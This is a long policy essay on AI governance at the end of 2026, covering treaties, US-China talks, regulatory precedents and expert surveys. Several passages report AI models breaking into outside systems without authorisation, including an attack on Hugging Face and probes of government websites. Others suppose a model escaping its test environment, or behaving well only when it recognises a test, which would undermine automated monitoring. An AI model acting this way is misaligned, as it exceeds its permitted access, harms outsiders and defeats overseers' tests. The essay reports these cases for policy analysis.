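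The nuclear treaties show that bitter rivals can accept inspections when they fear a common disaster, but also how easily such agreements can end when relations worsen or a party no longer thinks the limits serve its interests. Nuclear negotiators had an easier task in one respect, because a missile silo has only one purpose, while a data centre can switch from an approved project to a forbidden one without any change that a satellite could see. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

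The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example of how a ban can fail without verification. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining. An unverified ban on dangerous AI could fail in the same way, and it could also lead the countries that complied to believe it was working.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

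In July 2026, AI company employees including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for tools to pace AI development because society may need "the option to buy time" if AI begins to speed up its own progress.

The statement's signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone outside the companies to confirm that everyone was doing so, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". Their request is fairly modest, because developing a way to verify a limit does not commit a government to adopting one.

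The debate sharpened in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States to coordinate a slowdown with China. Critics doubted that the companies meant it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Such efforts give governments a reason to judge companies by their lobbying as well as their statements, although a company can sincerely want a global limit and still oppose a local rule that would bind it more than its rivals.

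Bessent rejected a slowdown. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause", and if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that binds both countries and lets each check the other, which is what the employees wanted to make possible. But if Bessent meant literally that nothing else matters, no realistic penalty could outweigh the gain from cheating, and each side would have to assume that the other thought so too.

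China's public position gives Bessent some support. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance. Many in China also saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. This suspicion has some logic, since Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of China's and a freeze would preserve that lead.

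However, President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Donald Trump, by contrast, wrote in mid-September that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. A Chinese official could therefore reverse Bessent's argument and say that China can't pause because the Americans won't.

Some leading Chinese scientists have supported firm limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in a statement from Beijing calling for international red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scientists chose to take part in a dialogue on AI safety, so their views may not be typical of Chinese researchers. Finke proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about which risks matter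 most and how to address them. That would be a better guide to what the two sides could agree on.

### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

The AI summits are the broadest of the international talks and have produced the fewest obligations. Governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have led to declarations and company promises, but no binding limits on frontier AI. Lensen compares them to the annual climate conferences, which in his view have not brought the systemic change people deserve.

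The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can inform governments but not bind them. China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention, which is still not in force. The convention also excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, so it leaves out much of what would matter most in a race between great powers.

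The United States and China have made more progress with each other, the route that experts in the CFR survey considered most likely to lead to a binding framework. Before the leaders' September summit in Washington, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, correctly predicted that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that narrower cooperation was possible. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the two-day meeting ended without a formal AI agreement, but the governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

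The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows that two governments can describe the same agreement differently when there is no joint text.

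Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw some value in the result. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Regular contact between officials can continue when relations between leaders worsen, but only if both governments keep sending people with the authority to act.

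By mid-November the U.S.-China alert channel was still unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. Shared testing methods could later help with verification, since inspectors from both sides would have to agree on what a test result means. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

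Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The new pledge covers far more than the statement Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

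The pledge would also be far harder to verify. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Inspectors would need access to military command systems, which no great power is likely to allow. Even with that access, an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds might count as "involved". The pledge may still influence how the two armed forces design their systems, but neither can rely on the other to keep it.

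Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on which incidents require a warning would be a realistic next step, because it would need no inspectors and no limit on either country's AI. One test of such an agreement would be whether it requires a warning when a model escapes from a company's test environment and attacks computers in the other country.

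## What reasons do optimists give, and do they hold up?

Optimists have good reasons to expect more regulation of AI, but weaker reasons to expect it in time. Aviation and medicines show that rules can make a dangerous technology much safer, though this took decades and often followed a disaster. The AI incidents of 2026 led to promises and proposed laws within weeks, but no new federal statute had passed by early December. Other optimists expect private regulators or better defences to do more good than statutes.

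### Aviation and medicines

Flying has become more than 1,000 times safer, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) gives regulation part of the credit. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on the history of medicines to argue for a system of approval for frontier AI. The main American laws on both came slowly, and mostly after people had died:

| Year | Law | What came before it | What it added |
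|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Pure Food and Drug Act | Campaigns against contaminated food and fake cures | Power to act against false labels |
| 1926 | Air Commerce Act | Frequent crashes, and requests from the industry itself | Licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft |
| 1938 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people | Evidence of safety before sale, and factory inspections |
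| 1958 | Federal Aviation Act | Mid-air collisions, including one that killed 128 people | One agency for air safety and air traffic |
| 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments | Thalidomide, which harmed more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States | Proof that a medicine works |

The United States had no federal law on air safety until 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and no single agency responsible for it until 55 years after. AI law has come faster. The EU's AI Act entered into force less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. But aircraft changed more slowly than AI does, so regulators could learn from one generation of aircraft before the next arrived. If the 1,000-fold improvement in safety took about 65 years, the risk of flying fell by about 10% a year. That pace would offer little reassurance about AI, because the most capable versions change every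 few months.

Regulation was only one cause of the improvement. Jet engines and radar also helped, and airlines had a commercial reason to prevent crashes, because fear of crashes reduces ticket sales. An AI company has less of this incentive when its product harms someone who isn't a customer, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

The history of medicines shows how much regulators depend on the information they can demand. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, without checking whether the solvent was poisonous. No law required it to check. *Certified Safe* describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine. The agency could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol.

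The 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that law to keep asking for more data on thalidomide, and the agency never approved it for sale as a sedative. Most of the babies it harmed were born in countries whose regulators had no such power. This is good evidence for the optimists, because one official with the legal power to ask for more data prevented a disaster in the United States that nobody had predicted.

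Aviation regulators can demand even more. They require detailed documents and independent checks, and companies that ignore these requirements face legal consequences. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends that AI regulators learn from this approach. One standard it cites, DO-178C, requires engineers to link each thing an aircraft's software must do to the code that does it and to a test showing that the code works. Nobody can do this for a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training instead of from instructions an engineer wrote. *Catastrophic Liability* accepts that aviation's technical standards may not apply directly to AI and claims only that the broader principles do.

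Even a mature regulator can come to depend on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, and it did not fully understand a new control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. The AI Office has far fewer specialists and no comparable body of technical knowledge, so it would find it much harder to avoid the same mistake.

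### Will an accident bring action?

Most respondents in the CFR survey thought a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) makes a related argument about the United States. Baird wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission on AI, and cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as precedents for building "rapid consensus".

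Neither precedent was very fast. The commission on intelligence after the Cold War reported in 1996, more than four years after the Soviet Union broke up. Congress created the 9/11 Commission more than a year after the attacks and passed the main law based on its work in December 2004. A commission on AI that took three years would be advising on systems several generations old. But Baird says some steps, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies, shouldn't wait for a commission.

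Disasters seem to produce good laws when someone has already drafted one. Congress had been considering a new drug law for about five years when the sulfanilamide deaths led it to act. Before the 1962 drug law, Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies over high prices, and the bill was close to failing until the thalidomide disaster revived it. Its most important provision required proof that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The rule proved valuable, but it came mostly from the existing bill.

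A disaster can also produce a rule that fits the last accident too closely. After the Titanic sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, governments required ships to carry more. The owners of the Eastland, a passenger ship that already tended to tip, added lifeboats and rafts. Soon afterward, in July 1915, it rolled over in the Chicago River and 844 people died. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight. Similarly, an AI law written in anger after a model escaped from a test might ban realistic testing, which would leave companies knowing less about what their models can do.

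Some disasters change the law very little. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In response, Congress made it free to freeze one's credit file but did not pass a general law on data security. Most of the victims could not point to a particular loss, and they had no organisation to press their case. Many harms from AI could leave victims in the same position.

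*Radical Optionality* suggests preparing for an accident without deciding in advance what to ban. Governments would build strong regulators, give them flexible powers and ensure they could get information from companies. This would deal with the main weakness of the accident argument, since officials would not have to start from nothing in the week after a disaster. But a legislature would still have to be willing to grant those powers beforehand, and opponents could reasonably object to giving a regulator wide powers for purposes not yet defined.

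### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a month in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's had reached US and Australian government websites. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The responses came quickly, but most of them relied on the companies:

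| Response | When | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's laws on AI verifiers and auditors | Signed 9 September | Verification is voluntary; auditors must register from 2029 |
| Attempts to fast-track two safety bills in the Senate | September | None, because Republican senators blocked them |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | 25 September | None; the company chose to pause |
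| Safety accord between President Trump and six companies | 29 September | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Three bills on frontier AI in Congress | Pending on 4 December | None unless they pass |

The California laws are the only statutes in the table, and the September disclosures can't have caused them. The legislature last acted on the first of them on 26 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A California Senate press release says that law put into effect a recommendation from the governor's expert panel. The Hugging Face attack in July may have made the governor more willing to sign, but the idea was older. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, three states now have laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. The first of these laws took effect before any of the year's incidents.

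The accord commits companies to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Even so, the accord was a striking change from earlier that month, when Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax".

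By December the proposals in Congress had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. The liability provision closely fits the incidents of 2026, which probably influenced it. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it had one Republican backer.

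So far, the incidents have changed what politicians propose more than what the law requires. They only partly test the accident argument, because nobody died, and a disaster with thousands of victims would put far more pressure on Congress. Relying on an accident is also uncomfortable, since the optimist has to hope for one serious enough to move a legislature but small enough for society to recover from.

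### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will have more time than most forecasters predict. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that people can control AI without first making a scientific breakthrough, and that its effects will depend on how fast organisations learn to use it. A normal technology in this sense can still be important, as electricity was. In slides of the same title for a World Bank event, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

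The argument distinguishes three stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people and organisations change how they work. The last stage is usually slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. A hospital that buys an AI system likewise has to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If most of the danger lies in this last stage, regulators can watch the early users and act before everyone else follows.

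Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A government would strengthen what an attacker might target, for example by fixing software flaws faster, instead of trying to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands. They argue that drastic measures based on the belief that superintelligent AI would be uncontrollable would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting AI to a few licensed companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences.

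They offer this as the most likely outcome, not a certainty, and some of it can be checked. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement between the two views in its title. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI development accelerates within a few years. Both sides expected AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, unless strong general AI came first, but also to keep failing at some routine tasks. They thought it would remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability. Fast progress on tests in 2026 is consistent with these forecasts, and cases of models straying onto government websites during a test support the point about reliability.

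The events of 2026 are harder to fit with the idea that slow adoption gives society time. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so customers had not yet adopted them. A company can also use its own model for AI research without waiting for cautious customers to adopt it. And an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model, even if few hospitals have bought it.

Slow adoption can also delay the defences. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public. The US government had earlier aimed to move its own systems to newer methods by 2035. AI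 found the weaknesses much faster than thousands of organisations can replace their software.

The same episode shows resilience working. The companies told the government first and withheld their methods, and newer standards unaffected by the weaknesses already existed. Society had spent years preparing for the threat of quantum computers, and that preparation turned out to be useful against this one.

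People who reject the thesis that AI is normal technology can still accept much of its advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, argues that treating AI as merely another tool is deeply wrong, but that the policy conclusions may still be right because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. In a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, the vast majority of experts wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience. Wanting this is little evidence that they expect institutions to do so. Unlike the case for waiting to regulate, the case for resilience doesn't depend on AI moving slowly.

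### Few developers to regulate

So few companies build frontier AI that a regulator could visit all of them. A Lawfare article written soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order argued that governments should oversee how companies develop the systems that need the most computing power, as well as how people use them. Belfield argues for controlling chips because their manufacture is similarly concentrated.

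The September accord supports part of this argument. Six companies signed it (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia), few enough that their leaders could all meet the president on one day. A government would have needed years to reach the same agreement with thousands of restaurants or farms. Having so few companies also makes it easier to tell who is responsible when a model causes harm.

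Concentrated supply does not guarantee control, even over physical goods. Hashim and colleagues describe congressional hearings in December about the alleged diversion of Nvidia's chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known of any diversion. Whatever the investigations find, Nvidia's dominance as a supplier has not been enough to establish where all its chips went.

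Models spread more easily than chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a few actors controlled. AI moves quickly between states, companies and other groups, which makes access harder to control. Costs can also fall suddenly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was low enough to surprise much of the industry.

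DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which anyone could then download and modify. A rule that binds the six companies would not reach people who run such a copy on their own computers, but it could still reduce risk by giving everyone else time to prepare. Suppose freely available models are seven months behind the frontier, which is about how far Finke puts Chinese models behind American ones. A regulator that discovers a dangerous capability in a frontier model has roughly seven months to warn hospitals, banks and software companies before it becomes widely available. If the gap shrinks to two months, the rule helps much less.

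The few-developers argument is therefore strong for discovering new dangers but weak for containing old ones. It would also weaken if there were dozens of frontier developers by 2035, as 54% of CFR respondents expected.

### Public demand

Surveys consistently find that people want AI rules, and politicians may eventually have to respond. Hashim and colleagues cite a new Transformer poll in which voters said they want the next president to support a slowdown. They also note that none of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. After the midterm elections, Democrats will control Congress from January.

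People can demand action on AI without agreeing on what to do. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described legislators as still divided in mid-September, in the middle of the alarm. Voters who want "guardrails" may be thinking of chatbots that talk to children, lost jobs or data centres that raise electricity bills. California's governor signed 13 bills on children's safety online and seven on data centres that month, so politicians can satisfy much of the demand without regulating frontier models.

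American gun law shows that strong support in opinion polls doesn't guarantee legislation. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate the next April, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents cared more about the issue than most supporters did, and the Senate's rules let a minority block the bill. AI doesn't yet divide the parties as sharply as guns do, which gives its regulation a better chance, but Trump has already blamed the "Radical Left" for concern about AI risk.

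Public demand also helps only with getting rules adopted. Voters can force a legislature to pass a law, but they can't tell whether the regulator has hired anyone who understands AI models.

### Using AI to regulate AI

AI could make a small regulator more productive. Suppose a company hands over records of 10,000 sessions in which its models worked alone, and ten contain a serious incident. An AI system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would leave officials about 109 sessions to read. A team the size of the AI Office's safety unit could read those in a few days.

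There is already some evidence that AI can do part of a regulator's work. The UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, free software that runs tests on AI models automatically, and researchers commonly use one model to grade another's answers. These examples don't show that any regulator has enforced a rule better because of AI, which would be more useful evidence.

The calculation above also assumes that the records are complete and that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, automated testing will be faster and cheaper than human testing but will give the same wrong result. A regulator's AI may share the blind spots of the models it checks, particularly if it comes from one of the companies under investigation. Officials would need to test it on incidents they had planted and read a random sample of the sessions it had cleared.

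A government that wants these tools also has to buy computing power and hire people who can judge the results.

### Confidence without new statutes

Some people doubt that new laws will work but are still confident that society can govern AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, has long argued that developers should be free to try new technologies by default, and that courts, existing agencies and voluntary standards can deal with the harms that appear. Thierer was on the panel of Brookings' 2023 webinar *Frontier AI Regulation* with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who proposes private regulators, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

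Thierer's approach works best for harms that are small, visible and easy to trace. Someone who loses money because of a faulty chatbot can sue, and the next company learns from the case. Like liability law in general, it works badly if the first serious harm is a catastrophe. Supporters can fairly reply that a licensing authority might also miss the danger, while delaying medicines and other benefits.

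Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) makes a more political argument in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Members of the new Congress want what Londono regards as heavy-handed regulation, but Trump could veto it. Londono sees an opening for a light law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is a sensible prediction about what could become law, since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. But a law the president would sign may not be strong enough to reduce the risk.

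Dean Ball, one of the two former advisers who warned in May that Washington lacked urgency about AI, has proposed a system of private governance. The government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Companies that chose to take part would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also removes one of their reasons to be careful, so the private bodies' standards would have to do more to make them careful than the threat of being sued.

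Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, go further and would make private regulation compulsory. They argue that legislatures and regulators can't turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and that relying on industry to write the technical rules leaves decisions about values to people nobody elected. In a regulatory market, the government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences.

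Competition could attract specialists whom a public agency can't afford, and would give private regulators a reason to invest in their own AI tools. It could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Hadfield and Clark would have the government supervise private regulators to address this risk, but that works only if the government can tell a good regulator from a lax one.

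Rare disasters make this very difficult. Suppose that companies under a good private regulator have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and companies under a lax one have a 1% chance. After ten years the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has a chance of about 90%. The government would probably see that both had clean records and that one charged less. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, so it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

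The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes an April 2024 workshop where 33 experts discussed the main obstacles to such a framework and how to put it into practice. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the framework would regulate, and Hadfield was working with OpenAI when the two published an earlier version of the idea in 2023. These ties are a reason to look closely at who would choose the private regulators, though they don't make the argument wrong.

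Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its ratings affect their insurance premiums, and each operator knows that an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. A public regulator that can close plants also backs up the institute. AI companies have some of the same interest in preventing one another's accidents, but so far no American regulator has comparable powers over them.

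California is now trying a voluntary version. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations and that, from 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. Two of the three bills in Congress would also rely on independent verifiers, so California's experience could soon matter well beyond the state.

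### How views have shifted at Brookings

Work from the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, covers much of this range. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk for the time being. It argued that they should spend most of their effort on more urgent problems, but also work to understand the threat as AI became more general. In September 2026, Brookings returned to the subject with *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, which put the question to scholars from across the institution.

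Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, is confident in public oversight but sceptical of companies' promises. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he calls for a way to make AI companies decide in the public interest. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a narrower law, at least at first. It would cover only large risks in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control that lawmakers can clearly describe and measure.

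A short list would be easier for Congress to pass and for a small regulator to enforce. But the three risks are not equally easy to measure. An evaluator can count the software flaws a model finds and ask biologists to judge its advice. Testing whether a model would escape human control is much harder.

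## Why do experts disagree, and how reliable are their judgements?

Experts who know the same facts about AI disagree partly because they expect it to advance at different speeds and worry about different harms. Where they work also influences their views. It is hard to tell how reliable their judgements of governance are, because few forecasts about AI laws and treaties can be checked yet. The surveys also reached few regulators or people outside the West.

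### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and took catastrophic risk more seriously.

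These outlooks could lead to different views of regulation. A person who sees AI as a tool may expect existing law to be enough, because a court can hold someone responsible for misusing a tool. A person who expects AI to resist control will probably doubt any rule that applies only after release. But Field did not ask about confidence in regulation, so this link is conjecture.

Occupation made a large difference to some answers. These are average levels of agreement, from 1 to 5:

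| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, but the most likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks. However, the groups were tiny. There were probably seven safety researchers, since every average for them is a whole number divided by seven, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

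Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that link may arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, in some cases an argument for taking AI risk seriously, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think that better information alone would end the disagreement.

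### How fast AI will advance

Researchers who expect more from AI have different worries from those who expect less. In the UCL survey, 51% thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

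Experts disagree partly over whether trends are evidence. One of Field's participants objected to a passage that projected rapid progress, arguing that anyone who could predict the future from a graph would be rich from the stock market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares AI to a tsunami that most people can now see coming, though they still disagree about its size and timing. This comparison is an essayist's impression, offered without data.

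How fast experts expect AI to advance should affect their confidence in governance. A law that takes five years to apply looks adequate to someone who expects AI to change gradually, but nearly useless to someone who expects it to transform research within two years. Other expectations about AI seem to matter less. In the survey by Brandt and Segal, most people expected fragmented governance whether they foresaw a few frontier developers or dozens.

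### Which harm they have in mind

When Field asked participants for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another was thinking of slow damage to society, such as rising inequality and fake news that erodes a shared view of the world. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, twice the share among men.

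Experts may disagree about whether governments can manage AI because they have different harms in mind. Discrimination law, courts and agencies can already address biased hiring software, but there is no tested remedy for an AI system escaping control. Two experts could therefore give opposite answers to the same survey question and each be right about the harm they mean. Surveys rarely ask people which harm they had in mind when they judged a regulator, so nobody knows how much disagreement this explains.

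The camps also overlap more than their arguments suggest. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Employers, governments and countries

Pew found a 21-point gap between university and company experts in distrust of companies, which is the best evidence on whether employers influence experts' views. The UCL survey found smaller differences. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to worry about hype (7% against 4%), and almost none of them named AI's environmental impact. But Pew's experts gave similar answers about the government wherever they worked, so employers seem to affect trust in companies more than trust in government.

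People's general view of the state probably has a large effect on their confidence in AI regulation, but the evidence comes mostly from the public, whose trust in the US government on AI shifted with the party in power. The evidence on experts is limited to individual examples. One of Field's participants complained that the United States was copying "the incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" by restricting AI. That participant might expect a regulator to enforce its rules strictly and still oppose them.

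Data on how experts' views differ by country are almost entirely about technology rather than governance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports surveys by the research group AI Impacts, including one of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. In all three of the group's surveys since 2016, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task sooner than those whose first degree was from North America did.

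Balbontin (2026), in *Balancing Optimism With Anxiety*, surveyed 32 think tanks for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Of the 14 outside Western alliances, 13 (93%) were optimistic about technological change, compared with 14 of the 18 in allied countries (78%). These numbers are too small to show a clear divide. O’Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in Britain and the rest of their sample. The idea that experts in Singapore, for example, trust regulators more than experts in the United States do is still a guess based on public opinion.

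### Who answers the surveys

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer:

| Survey | Answers used, out of people or organisations invited | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 of about 20,000 (14%) | Authors at AI conferences |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 of 99,516 (4%) | University researchers |
| Field | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | Academics |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 of 203 (14%) | European academics and think-tank staff |
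| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 of 350 (32%) | Current and former US officials |
| Balbontin | 32 of more than 60 (about half) | Think tanks that favour open trade |

The UCL team's own response rate, 7.6%, is higher because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't. But if 40% of all researchers distrust AI companies, and those researchers are twice as likely to answer as the rest, about 57% of respondents would be distrustful. Emailing ten times as many people would make this figure more precise, but it would still be about 17 percentage points too high.

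The largest gap in the surveys is the shortage of regulators. Pew and the European Delphi reached few people in government. The security survey reached many officials, but defending a country differs from supervising companies. As a result, the evidence on enforcement includes little from the people who know most about how long a contested case takes or what an inspector can find.

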